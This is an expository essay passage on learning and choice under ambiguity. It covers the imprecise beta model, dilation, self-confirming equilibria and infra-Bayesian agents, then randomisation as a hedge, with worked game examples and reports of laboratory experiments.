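Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a method for predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. The version for two outcomes is the imprecise beta model. A player who has seen k of n strangers join uses it to set his range for the next stranger:

> from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

The number s, which he fixes in advance, controls how slowly he learns. The lower limit is the frequency of joining he would have seen if he had met s more strangers and all of them had refused. The upper limit assumes that all of them had joined. Before he has seen anyone, the range runs from 0 to 1. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) interprets s as the number of observations needed to halve that width.

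Suppose s is 2 and the player uses maximin. After one stranger joins, his range runs from 1/3 to 1, so joining is worth at least 3.3 and he stays out. After two strangers join, the range runs from 1/2 to 1, so joining is worth at least 5 and he joins.

He waits longer when he loses less by waiting. If a share f of strangers join and his record matches it, the lower limit of his range passes 0.4 after about 0.8/(f − 0.4) observations, which is 4 when f is 0.6 and 80 when f is 0.41. He loses 10f − 4 on average in each round he waits, so his total loss is about 8 in both cases, or two rounds of the safe payoff. A lucky start can also lead him to join when he shouldn't. In a town where only 30 per cent of strangers join, the first two both join 9 per cent of the time, which is enough for him to join. He soon corrects this mistake, because each failed partnership lowers his range.

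Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2. With s close to zero, a player who sees one stranger join concludes that everybody joins, and with a very large s he never learns anything. Bernard also compares s = 1 with standard statistical tests, using a sequence of eight successes and two failures. The usual tests of whether the true chance of success is at most one half give results from 11/1024 to 56/1024, depending on their conventions. With s = 1, the imprecise beta model gives exactly those two figures as its lower and upper probabilities.

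The model also distinguishes ignorance from evidence that the odds are even. A player who starts with equal weight on every value of q predicts 0.5 both before he has met anyone and after 100 of 200 strangers have joined. With s = 2, the model's range of predictions is 0 to 1 before he has met anyone and 0.495 to 0.505 after he has met the 200 strangers.

### Starting beliefs that block learning

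The player in the imprecise beta model starts with a range from 0 to 1, but he is not completely ignorant, because each prior in his belief set carries only as much weight as s observations. A long record therefore outweighs it. Without some such limit, evidence may have no effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. Unlike Bewley's inertia, it concerns opinions rather than actions.

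Suppose strangers join nine times in ten in friendly towns and three times in ten in wary ones, and the player thinks the chance that he is in a friendly town could be anything from 0 to 1. Each time he sees a stranger join, the odds that the town is friendly triple. But tripling odds of zero leaves them at zero, so the bottom of his range stays at 0 however many strangers join. If the bottom of his range is 0.01 instead, three joins in a row raise it to 0.21. His lowest q is then 0.43, which is high enough for him to join.

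The cure requires him to rule out chances below 0.01 before he has any evidence against them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains why this troubles philosophers who think that beliefs should reflect only evidence. Some of them adopted belief sets to avoid arbitrary priors, and the paper sets out Roger White and Aron Vallinder's charge that agents with such beliefs get stuck. Escaping seems to require the sort of assumptions these philosophers wanted to avoid. According to the encyclopedia, Walley answers that a completely empty prior is a trivial model that nobody should expect to be useful in practice.

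Observation errors can prevent learning even in the imprecise beta model. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a medical test that occasionally produces false positives and false negatives. If the error rate is above zero, a researcher who starts with Walley's belief set and sees only test results never narrows the range of probabilities that the next patient is ill, however many people take the test.

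The same thing happens to a partnership player who relies on reports that are wrong one time in a hundred. His belief set includes priors under which it is almost certain that everybody joins. A refusal he saw himself would disprove that, but under those priors he can explain every reported refusal as an error. Under other priors, he can do the same with reports that strangers joined, so the range stays at 0 to 1. Such a small error rate would barely affect a learner with one ordinary prior. Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians should consider starting from stronger beliefs. Their result matters for learning another agent's intentions, because a learner can usually infer them only from imperfect signs.

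### Caution that confirms itself

So far we have assumed that the player can watch strangers while he stays out, but often he can't. If he turns down a partnership, he may never find out whether the other player would have joined, so n stays at zero and his range stays at 0 to 1.

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) show that this can continue indefinitely in a large population whose members play the same game repeatedly. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does the best he can given beliefs that fit everything he has observed. He may still be wrong about what would happen if he did something else.

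In their example, a player can take a sure payoff slightly above 1, say 1.2, or play one of two matching games against a stranger. In each, both players choose heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays the player 2 if the choices match and 1 if they don't, while the high-stakes game pays 4 or nothing. Half of the strangers choose heads, so the low-stakes game pays 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game 2.

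A player with a single belief never takes the sure payoff, because betting on the side he thinks strangers choose more often is worth at least 2 to him in the high-stakes game. He doesn't settle in the low-stakes game either, because he learns from experience that it is worth only 1.5. A maximin player who has always taken the sure payoff knows nothing about the strangers. His worst case is 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes game, so he keeps taking the sure 1.2 and gives up 0.8 every time. A player who is less averse to ambiguity can get stuck in the low-stakes game, because he has learned the odds there but not in the high-stakes game.

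Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity. Each player knows the value of what he usually does and is unsure about everything else, so greater aversion makes him less willing to change. Their example rules out randomising. A player who could commit to a fair coin toss in the high-stakes game would guarantee himself an average of 2, and so would never accept 1.2. But a coin toss doesn't help the maximin partnership player.

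The trap exists because what the player sees depends on what he does. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds that several otherwise different definitions of equilibrium coincide when players can observe their payoffs and learn the same things whatever they do. A public record of who joined and who refused could therefore let the partnership player escape the trap without changing his rule.

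Players with a single prior can also stop learning because they avoid a risk. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a decision-maker who learns optimally and can either take a risk and see its outcome, or avoid it and learn nothing. She may experiment for a while, but once she chooses to avoid the risk, she gets no new evidence and so avoids it forever. However, she considers the value of information before she stops experimenting.

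A maximin player may never experiment, even if he plans far ahead. Suppose he will play 100 rounds in one town, sees what strangers do only when he joins, and thinks q might be 0.3 throughout. If it is, each round of joining lowers his expected payoff by 1 and gives him no useful information. Any plan that includes a trial therefore has a worst case below the 400 he gets by always staying out.

Minimax regret leads to a different choice. Suppose he knows that q is either 0.3 or 0.9. If he never joins, his regret can be as high as 500. He could instead join for ten rounds and continue only if at least seven strangers join. In a wary town, he loses 10 during the trial and about 1 more on average because of the small chance that the result misleads him. In a friendly town, he loses about 6 on average because he might give up too early. The trial therefore reduces his maximum regret from 500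 to about 11.

### Partners who change

The imprecise beta model assumes that the player samples from a fixed population, or at least that the order of his observations doesn't matter. A single partner who can change her mind violates both assumptions. Suppose she joins in the first 20 rounds and then stops. With s = 2, the player keeps joining until his lower limit, 20/(22 + m) after m refusals, falls below 0.4. He therefore joins for another 29 rounds and gets nothing in any of them, so here he is not cautious enough.

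If he counted only the last ten rounds, he would leave after six refusals, but his range would never be narrower than 1/6, however long she had been reliable. At the other extreme, he could assume that she chooses a new q every round, unconstrained by earlier values. His range would then always be 0 to 1, whatever her record.

That assumption may be right if the other player wants him to lose. Suppose she knows his learning rule, and always joins when he stays out and refuses when he joins. He sees her decision in every round, so his record of her improves while he stays out, until the lower limit passes 0.4 and he joins. She then refuses until he leaves again. In the long run she joins in about 40 per cent of rounds, always when he stays out. He averages 1.6, while a player who ignored the record and always stayed out would receive 4. A swindler or a competitor might behave like this, but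 a partner with the payoffs of the original game would have no reason to, since she would also give up the 10 from a successful partnership.

A partner's behaviour can change even if the partner isn't hostile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent surrounded by other learners faces an environment that changes as they learn. Training methods that adjust an agent to past results assume that the future will resemble the past, and the paper notes that in practice this leads to poor behaviour, especially when the agents' interests partly conflict.

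### Modelling someone who is modelling you

The player could consider hypotheses about how his partner changes instead of assuming a fixed q. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if a Bayesian learner's hypotheses include the true account of how everyone behaves, his predictions converge on the truth, even when the other agents are learning. Economists call this condition a grain of truth, after Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 work.

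The condition is hard to meet when two similar learners face each other. Suppose each partnership player assumes that the other joins with some fixed probability and tries to estimate it. Both are wrong, because both change their behaviour as they learn. If one player adds the hypothesis that his partner is estimating a fixed probability for him, he becomes a more sophisticated learner than the one he imagines. If she makes the same improvement, his hypotheses no longer include the way she learns. An equally capable partner is always one layer beyond his hypotheses, however many layers he adds.

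Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by having each agent form hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself. They use a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. This lets an agent's hypotheses cover all computable universes and still include agents of its own kind. Their agents meet the grain-of-truth condition and can predict each other consistently, but they are theoretical ideals. The result shows that the condition is not contradictory, but not how an agent with limited computing power could meet it.

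Such an agent may also treat its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of one program in the partnership game could each expect the other to match its choice, so both would join. This reasoning is controversial because neither copy's decision causes the other's. Under orthodox causal decision theory, an agent should ignore such evidence when choosing.

Accurate predictions may not end a player's caution. Someone who always stays out can correctly predict that he will receive a payoff of 4 in every round and still not know whether anybody would have joined.

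### Messages that widen the range

Evidence can also make a player less certain than he was before. Suppose the partner tosses a fair coin to decide whether to join, so q is exactly 0.5. Joining is worth 5 and the player joins. Before he acts, a messenger who has seen the coin announces either that she will join or that she will refuse. The messenger either always tells the truth or always lies, and the player knows nothing about which. Let h be the chance that the messenger is honest, which could be anything from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

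> chance that she joins, after "she will join" = 0.5h / [0.5h + 0.5(1 − h)] = h
>
> chance that she joins, after "she will refuse" = 1 − h.

Either way, the player's range for q widens from a single value to everything between 0 and 1. The worst case for joining is now 0, so a maximin player stays out whatever the messenger says.

Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with White's puzzle about a painted coin, which has the same structure. White objects that someone with no idea whether to trust the message apparently learns nothing from it about the coin. According to the article, the message is irrelevant only if h is exactly one half. At any other value it is evidence one way or the other, and a player who considers every value of h must allow for all the possibilities.

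This defence explains the beliefs but doesn't make the resulting choice look any better. Before he hears the message, the player can compare four plans:

| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Join whatever the messenger says | 5 | 5 |
| Stay out whatever the messenger says | 4 | 4 |
| Join only after "she will join" | 2 + 5h | 2 |
| Join only after "she will refuse" | 7 − 5h | 2 |

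Before the message arrives, maximin recommends joining whatever it says, but once it arrives, maximin recommends staying out. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The player expects to do worse by 1 if he hears the message, so he would pay up to 1 not to hear it. A player with a single belief would never pay to avoid free information, because he could always ignore it.

The conflict arises because his worst case depends on the message. He guards against a liar after hearing "she will join" and against an honest messenger after hearing "she will refuse", although no single messenger can be both. The worst case for Ui's investors also depends on the signal they receive, which is why they stay out.

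Bauch (2023), in *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise*, finds a milder conflict when people communicate through an unreliable channel. Suppose a partner will contribute an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. She can send only "high" or "low". The player tries to match her contribution, and both lose the square of any difference. The channel randomly replaces at most one message in five, but nobody knows how often the replacement is "high". Without any message, the player would choose 0.5. If he were sure that "high" was genuine, he would choose 0.75.

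His best plan in advance is to choose 0.7 after "high" and 0.3 after "low". When he receives "high", he considers the possibility that every replaced message becomes "high". A third of all "high" messages would then be errors, so he chooses 0.67 instead of 0.7. If he had received "low", he would have considered the possibility that every replaced message becomes "low". Bauch proves that, with squared losses, a maximin receiver generally reacts less to a message than he had planned to.

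### Keeping plans and choices consistent

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider remedies that change how a person updates his beliefs or limit which belief sets he may hold. Either kind can make the player in the messenger case consistent, but each has a drawback.

One way to limit the belief set is to require that it treat the messenger's honesty after each message as a separate unknown. The set then includes a messenger who lies when he says "she will join" and tells the truth when he says "she will refuse". Joining could now be worth 0 even before a message arrives, so the player plans to stay out and does so. This makes his plan and his action consistent, but he gives up a plan that was worth 5 with any messenger he originally thought possible.

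He could instead change how he updates his beliefs, keeping only those that support his plan. After "she will join", he would discard every h below 0.4, and after "she will refuse", every h above 0.6. Joining would then be worth at least 4 after either message, so he would have no reason to abandon the plan. But he would be discarding beliefs because they conflicted with his plan, not because of anything he learned. A rule that discarded only beliefs under which the message was unlikely would not help, because each message has a probability of one half under every h.

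A maximin player could also keep all his beliefs and continue to judge the plan as a whole. His choice after one message then depends partly on what he would have received after the message he did not hear. Bauch notes that economists have long known that anyone who insists on both following through with plans and ignoring what can no longer happen ends up with ordinary Bayesian updating. A maximin player must therefore sometimes either abandon his plan or take into account what can no longer happen.

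### Assuming the worst only of what cannot be learned

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators developed for learning agents, gives up the second and weakens the grain-of-truth condition. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, it might be that a partner joins in at least six rounds out of ten, with no assumption about how she chooses the rounds. Each such hypothesis is a belief set, and the agent judges a plan by its lowest expected payoff within that set. It then averages these lowest payoffs across hypotheses, using ordinary prior probabilities.

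To update, the agent scales each belief by the probability that it gave to the observation, and also records the payoff it would have expected had it observed something else. In the messenger case, suppose the player has heard "she will join" and had planned to join after either message. For each h,

Joining now yields 5h from this message and 5(1 − h) from the other, for a total of 5. Staying out now yields 2 from this message and 5(1 − h) from the other, for a total of 2 at worst.

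He joins, as he had planned. The drawback is that he has to remember what he would have done, and what he expected to receive, after the message he didn't hear.

The theory's developers say that their agent assumes the worst only about things that are both unknown and unknowable, and they reject the description of it as always expecting the worst. They use maximin within a hypothesis because it ensures that, if the hypotheses are learnable and the agent is patient enough, the agent eventually does at least as well as any true hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case would not ensure this.

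A repeated partnership game shows the difference from plain maximin. Suppose the player will meet the same partner for 100 rounds and has two hypotheses: she always joins, or she may do anything. He considers the plan of joining until she first refuses and staying out afterwards. If she always joins, the plan earns 1,000. If she may do anything, the worst case is an immediate refusal, which leaves him with 396. Never joining earns 400. Plain maximin over both possibilities chooses 400 and never tries. An infra-Bayesian player who gives the first hypothesis a probability of w tries if

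> 1,000w + 396(1 − w) > 400,

which is true when w is above 0.7 per cent. In a single round, w would have to exceed 40 per cent. He can afford to test the partner because he has many rounds in which to benefit from what he learns.

One objection to planning for the worst is that bleak hypotheses, under which things go badly almost whatever the agent does, could dominate its choices. If every action has exactly the same payoff under a hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to each action's score and doesn't affect the choice. But the payoffs usually differ somewhat. If a meteor is about to strike, for example, working on a long project may be worthless, but saying goodbye to one's family is not. Critics worry that the agent would therefore spend much of its life saying goodbye instead of working on long projects.

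The developers reply that this depends on whether the agent puts the meteor strike and normal times in one belief set or treats them as separate hypotheses. Suppose the project is worth 10 in normal times and 0 if the meteor strikes, while goodbyes are worth 4 in normal times and 1 if it strikes. With one belief set, the worst case is 0 for the project and 1 for goodbyes, so the agent says goodbye. The developers accept the objection in this case. With separate hypotheses, given prior probabilities of 95 per cent for normal times and 5 per cent for a strike, the project scores 9.5 and goodbyes score 3.85, so the agent works on the project. It would say goodbye only if the meteor hypothesis had a probability above 6/7. A less probable meteor hypothesis can still affect decisions where preparing for the strike gives up almost nothing in normal times, such as whether to phone one's parents.

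The reply requires the agent to assign a probability to the bleak hypothesis, which may be impossible under Knightian uncertainty. It is also weaker when the bleak hypothesis is that another agent may do anything, because a safe action can then be much better than the alternative. Over 100 rounds, the partnership player could overcome this by running a test that risked little. But if one failed partnership would leave him with nothing in every later round, the worst case for the same plan is 0 instead of 396. He then tries a partnership only if w is above 40 per cent, as in a single round.

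## Randomising as a hedge: theory and experiments

A player who must choose once, before learning more about the other player, can sometimes protect himself by tossing a coin. This helps when each action does badly in a case where the other action does well. It doesn't help a maximin player in the partnership game, because staying out already gives him the same payoff in every case.

### The matching game

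Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each receives 10 if the choices match and nothing if they don't. One player thinks the probability q that the other will choose A is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. For this player, choosing A has an expected payoff of 10q, which is at least 4, and choosing B has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q), which is at least 2. Choosing by a fair coin flip matches the other player's choice half the time, so its expected payoff is 5 for every q.

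A maximin player prefers the fair coin to either letter and to any biased coin. If he chooses A with probability p, his lowest expected payoff is

> 6 − 2p when p is at least 1/2 (the worst case is q = 0.4)
>
> 2 + 6p when p is at most 1/2 (the worst case is q = 0.8).

Both expressions equal 5 at p = 1/2, and the lowest payoff is smaller at any other p. The coin helps because A does worst at q = 0.4 and B does worst at q = 0.8, and q can't have both values. A player with a single belief about q gains nothing from the coin. At q = 0.6, for example, A is worth 6 and the coin is worth 5.

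Hedging loses a lot when the other player favours A. If q is 0.8, the coin earns 5 instead of the 8 that A would have earned. The maximin player tosses the fair coin whenever the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, however strongly the rest of the range favours A. If the range runs from 0.49 to 0.99, A earns between 4.9 and 9.9, but he still tosses the coin. This protects him against a loss of 0.1 but may make him miss a gain of 4.9. If the bottom of the range rises to 0.51, he chooses A for certain.

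When both players reason like this, they match only half the time and average 5 each. Two players who acted on the midpoint of the same range would both choose A and receive 10. The coin-tossers cannot notice a mistake, because every choice averages 5 against someone tossing a coin.

A shared record of past choices could help them coordinate. Suppose everyone uses the imprecise beta model with s = 2 and sees the same list of strangers' choices. The whole range of probabilities for A moves above 0.5 once A is three choices ahead of B, and below 0.5 once B is three ahead. If people choose by tossing fair coins, one letter gets three ahead after nine choices on average, and everyone then switches to that letter.

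The minimax regret player also randomises, but he favours A. His regret is 6(1 − p) at q = 0.8 and 2p at q = 0.4, and these are equal when p = 3/4. For any range that includes 0.5, his probability of choosing A is the share of the range above 0.5. (The 5/6 in the partnership game is likewise the share of that range above 0.4.) With the range from 0.49 to 0.99, he chooses A with probability 0.98, while the maximin player still chooses it with probability 0.5. The minimax regret player mixes to limit how far he can fall short of the best choice, whereas maximin mixing makes the payoff the same at every q.

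| Way of choosing | Lowest payoff, judged before the toss | Lowest payoff, judged after the toss | Payoff at q = 0.6 | Payoff at q = 0.8 | Payoff if both players do this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A with probability 3/4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 |

### Before or after the coin lands

The coin is worth 5 only if the player looks for the worst case before the toss. If he looks for it afterwards, his worst case is 4 when the coin has picked A and 2 when it has picked B. The coin is then worth the average, 3, so he ignores it and chooses A. The minimax regret player also stops mixing, because A has a maximum regret of 2, B has a maximum regret of 6, and any mixture judged after the toss has a value between the two.

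Two players with the same beliefs, payoffs and rule can therefore act differently, with one always randomising and the other never doing so. The player who looks for the worst case later does better by the midpoint of the range, with 6 instead of 5.

Howard Raiffa argued for the earlier judgement in 1961, in a reply to Ellsberg. He proposed the coin hedge described above, in which a fair coin picks the colour and gives the unknown urn the same odds as the known one. He hoped this would make people doubt their dislike of the unknown urn. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009) answer in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* that someone can accept the whole argument and remain ambiguity averse, as long as they value the coin hedge more than a bet on either colour.

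Whether he should value it depends on how a theorist describes the coin. In one description, the only uncertain event is the colour of the ball, and each colour leads to a lottery with known odds. In the other, the coin toss is also an uncertain event, so there are four possible states: heads and yellow, heads and white, tails and yellow, tails and white. Dominiak and Schnedler recount a 1996 result by Eichberger and Kelsey about bettors whose pessimism takes the form of a convex capacity, a common way of giving extra weight to bad events. If such a bettor considers the coin fair and likes both colours equally, he wants to randomise under the first description and is indifferent to randomising under the second.

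Peter Klibanoff found a difficulty with the second description in 2001. Within that model, a bettor who treats the coin as independent of the urn can't be ambiguity averse, so a bettor who avoids the unknown urn and sees no value in the coin must suspect that the two are connected.

In the matching game, the suspicion is that the other player's choice depends on a coin she can't see. The coin is worth 3 if she might choose A with probability 0.4 whenever it picks A, and with probability 0.8 whenever it picks B. The player in the messenger example made a similar assumption when he guarded against a liar after one message and an honest messenger after the other. If nothing connects the other player's choice to the coin, a player can assess the risk correctly by judging the mixture before the toss.

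More recent theories allow for both judgements. Kota Saito's 2015 model gives the player a number between 0 and 1, here called t, for how far he regards a coin as a hedge. The value of a mixture is

> t × (its worst case judged before the toss) + (1 − t) × (its worst case judged after the toss).

In the matching game, the fair coin is worth 5t + 3(1 − t) = 3 + 2t. The player tosses it if t is above one half and chooses A if t is below. He never prefers a biased coin, because his valuation is linear in p between p = 1/2 and p = 1.

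Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang proposed in 2020 that whether randomising works as a hedge depends on whether the unknown facts are settled before or after the coin toss. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, explain the idea with a bag of coloured chips and a coin that picks which colour to bet on. If someone filled the bag before the toss, its contents can't depend on the coin, so randomising is an effective hedge. If someone fills it after the toss, a pessimist may fear that the contents will be the worst possible for whichever colour the coin picked, which makes the hedge useless to him. By this reasoning, a player in a matching game should regard a coin toss as a hedge if the other player has already sealed her choice in an envelope, but may not if she has yet to decide.

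For randomising to work as a hedge, even a player who trusts the coin has to act on its result. As with the urns, he may prefer to play A after the coin has picked B. Bade (2016) allows for this with players who carry out the plans they judged best beforehand when those plans specify definite actions, but may abandon some plans that involve randomising. Because they may abandon these plans, their behaviour can still differ from a Bayesian's.

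Calford (2020), in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, works out what this means in games, using an example in which Rowena and Colin have agreed to meet at one of two places but neither remembers which. Rowena gets 6 if they meet at her favourite place, 3 if they meet at his, and 0 if they miss each other. She can also phone him, which is embarrassing and gives her a payoff x of less than 2. If Colin phones her instead, she gets 2.

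If Rowena goes to her favourite place with probability 1/3 and to his with probability 2/3, her expected payoff is 2 whatever Colin does. Judged before she randomises, this mixture is better than phoning. But her favourite place requires a cocktail dress and his requires casual clothes, so she has to randomise before she gets dressed. Once dressed, she is committed to one place and could still miss him. When she knows nothing about what Colin will do, the mixture is worth 2t under Saito's formula, so she phones if t is below x/2.

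Calford proves that as players trust randomising less, the set of choices consistent with rational play grows or stays the same. With full trust, the set is the same as for ordinary expected-payoff players and excludes phoning. If x is 1 and Rowena phones, an observer can infer that her t is at most one half. If she goes to one of the two places instead, he learns much less, because he can't tell whether she randomised.

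The dispute is therefore partly about facts, such as whether the other player can react to the coin and whether the player tossing it can bind himself to the result. If she can't react and he can bind himself, Raiffa's order is the right one for a maximin player. But under that order, he still tosses a fair coin when nearly his whole range favours A, so getting the timing right doesn't prevent over-randomisation.

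### Opponents who can predict a fixed choice

So far, the other player's behaviour has not depended on how the decision-maker chooses. If the other player can predict the decision-maker's choices, randomising may help even a decision-maker who maximises expected payoff.

Suppose she now wants to avoid a match. He still gets 10 if the choices match, and she gets 10 if they differ. If he picks a definite letter, she guesses it correctly with probability g and chooses the other one. His expected payoffs are then

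> definite choice: 10(1 − g)
>
> fair coin that she can't see or predict: 5.

The coin is better whenever her guesses are better than chance. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, a definite choice is worth only 2. The rule that an expected-payoff player never needs a coin assumes that q stays the same however he decides. Here, tossing the coin changes the chance of a match, so the rule doesn't apply.

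In the original matching game, being predictable helps him. If she wants to match him and guesses his definite choice correctly 80 per cent of the time, that choice is worth 8 to him, while the coin is still worth only 5. A maximin player who treats q as a fixed but unknown number tosses the coin in both games, which is right against an opponent who can anticipate him but wrong with a partner who can.

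A player can also deliberately randomise with unknown odds, for example by choosing A or B with a draw from an urn whose contents nobody knows. Game theorists call this an Ellsberg strategy. Suppose she wants to avoid a match, and he may either guess her letter or take a certain 3, which would leave her with 7. If she uses a fair coin, guessing is worth 5 to him, so he guesses and she averages 5. If she uses the urn, his range for q is 0 to 1, and guessing either letter has a worst case of 0. A maximin player who distrusts his own coin then takes the 3, and she gets 2 more than she would with the coin. But if he chooses his guess by tossing a coin, and evaluates that gamble before the toss, he can guarantee himself 5 and her urn has no effect. Deliberate ambiguity therefore helps her only against opponents who won't or can't randomise.

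### Whether people want the coin

If ambiguity-averse people judge a coin as Raiffa did, they should prefer a randomised bet on the unknown urn to a bet on either colour. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this with 90 people, mostly students, at the University of Mannheim in 2008. They used a coin that a participant supplied and two urns, each holding 20 table-tennis balls. One urn had equal numbers of white and yellow balls, and the other had an unknown mixture. Participants valued a series of tickets by choosing between each ticket and 20 different sure amounts. A winning ticket paid 100 units of experimental money, worth 10 euro cents.

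One ticket, the "chameleon ticket", carried out Raiffa's proposal. The ticket became a bet on yellow from the unknown urn if the coin landed heads, and a bet on white if it landed tails. Dominiak and Schnedler paid out on every choice, with a separate draw for each ticket, because paying for one choice at random would have introduced a second randomising device.

After excluding two people with inconsistent answers, they classified 48 of the remaining 88 as ambiguity averse. Only 10 of these 48 valued the chameleon ticket above both single-colour tickets, while 14 valued it below both. The other 24 showed no preference for or against randomising. The pattern was similar among the 35 ambiguity-averse people who liked the two colours equally, for whom the theories' predictions are clearest: 6 liked randomising, 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. Ambiguity aversion was not significantly associated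 with a preference for randomising, and the association in the sample was slightly negative.

It is hard to explain why some people disliked the coin, since most of them didn't care which colour they received. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that they may have wanted to know their colour, disliked the loss of control, or disliked complicated tickets. A further test gave some support to the last explanation. They offered a ticket that became a bet on heads if the ball was yellow, and paid the person's own valuation of that bet if it was white. Someone who regards the coin and the urn as independent should value this ticket as much as a bet on heads, but 37 per cent of participants valued it less. These participants also tended to dislike the chameleon ticket. Klibanoff's explanation, that ambiguity-averse people suspect a connection between the coin and the urn, received only weak support.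 Among people who were neutral about randomising, 31 per cent of the ambiguity averse valued the two tickets differently, compared with 20 per cent of the ambiguity neutral, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Baillon and colleagues criticise the payment method. Because the stakes were small and every decision was paid, someone who thought about the experiment as a whole was already well insured and had little reason to want the coin. In an experiment by Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019), about half of the participants made choices that hedged, whether or not they were ambiguity averse. Baillon and colleagues object that people who were indifferent and chose at random would have produced the same result.

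Kuzmics and colleagues avoided the payment problem by giving each participant a single choice worth 10 dollars. They also tested whether people fail to use the coin because they don't understand what it does. The 364 participants, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, could bet on white from the urn with 49 white balls and 51 red, or on green or yellow from the unknown urn. In some groups, they could also let a coin toss choose between green and yellow. A fellow student drew the balls and then tossed the coin, so the result was binding.

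Before choosing, some groups watched short videos presenting the two sides of the timing dispute. The first took each colour of ball in turn and explained that the coin gives a one-in-two chance of winning whatever the colour. The second took each side of the coin in turn and explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Neither video recommended a choice. Where there was no real coin, the videos asked students to imagine one.

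| What students received before choosing | Bet on the 49 per cent urn, no coin offered | Bet on the 49 per cent urn, coin offered | Chose the coin when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description only | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| First video | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Second video | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, offering the coin did not significantly change how many students chose the 49 per cent urn. The first video raised the share who took the coin from about a quarter to two-thirds, although it contained no new information about their chances. Many students had evidently not worked out the hedge for themselves.

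Among the groups that had seen both videos, and so heard both sides, 23 per cent bet on the 49 per cent urn when a binding coin was on offer, compared with 58 per cent when they could only imagine a coin. This is roughly how maximin players would behave, because an imaginary coin doesn't commit them to anything. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people endorse ambiguity aversion after reflection, including its implication that they should take a binding hedge, though they acknowledge that they chose this comparison only after seeing the data. The choice of the 23 per cent is still hard to explain, because the coin offered better odds whichever ball came out. Theories about timing can't explain it either, because the toss followed the draw.

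### Random payment as an accidental hedge

Experiments that pay for one of several answers, picked at random, can also give participants a hedge, as in the earlier case of the partnership player offered two opposite bets. Baillon and colleagues tested how many ambiguity-averse people use this hedge, with 434 participants in the main study. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid 10 euros with the known bag and 10.20 euros with the unknown bag, so people who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

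Participants in the comparison group chose a colour and then a bag, and the researchers paid them for that one choice. Half of them chose the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die determined which bet counted. Someone who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning 10.20 euros whichever chip comes out, which is better than an even chance of winning 10 euros.

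The share who consistently preferred the known bag fell to between 25 and 29 per cent in these groups. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants considered each question separately, while the other half chose as though they had combined the questions and noticed the hedge. Participants most often chose the unknown bag twice, and they rarely chose the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue. This pattern is evidence against random answering, which would also have produced figures near 50 and 25 per cent but would have made all four combinations of bags equally common.

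The researchers also varied the order of events. In one group, participants drew a sealed envelope containing the question that would count before they made any choices. In another, the die roll came after the draw from the bags. If people judged the worst case after the randomisation, the first group should have shown more ambiguity aversion. The ambiguity-averse shares were 28.7 and 25.3 per cent, which did not differ significantly. This surprised Baillon and colleagues, who had expected the envelopes to discourage hedging. Li and colleagues also used sealed envelopes when they measured matching probabilities, so hedging may have led them to underestimate ambiguity aversion too.

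A follow-up study in 2020 tested Ke and Zhang's proposal by varying when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. Their theory implies that random selection provides no hedge if the experimenter fills the bag afterwards. Ambiguity aversion was nevertheless 11 percentage points lower with random selection than without it. This evidence is weak, because the difference was marginally significant and the pandemic stopped the study at 215 of the planned 320 participants (80 in each of four groups).

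The follow-up also tested whether participants were randomising in their heads. *Mixed Strategies in Games with Ambiguity Averse Agents* (Calford, 2016) points out that an experimenter can require participants to report a single action but can't stop them from randomising before they report it. If participants did this and thought as Ke and Zhang describe, more of them should have avoided the unknown bag when the experimenter filled it after they had chosen. Baillon and colleagues found no sign of such an increase.

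### A fault of the rules more than of people

A maximin player who judges the worst case before the coin is tossed always uses the coin in the matching game. In the experiments, however, most of the ambiguity-averse participants in Mannheim placed no extra value on the coin, and most of the students in Santa Barbara did not choose it until someone explained it. Some of those who chose it without an explanation may not have been hedging, since anyone who thinks green and yellow are equally likely is indifferent between the coin and a bet on either colour.

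Behaviour in games is similar. Calford (2020) reports that about 30 per cent of the participants in earlier experiments made choices that nobody with full trust in randomising would make. The choices of the other 70 per cent are consistent with full trust but do not prove it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found that people sometimes show a lasting preference for randomising between lotteries with known odds, but those lotteries contain no ambiguity to hedge.

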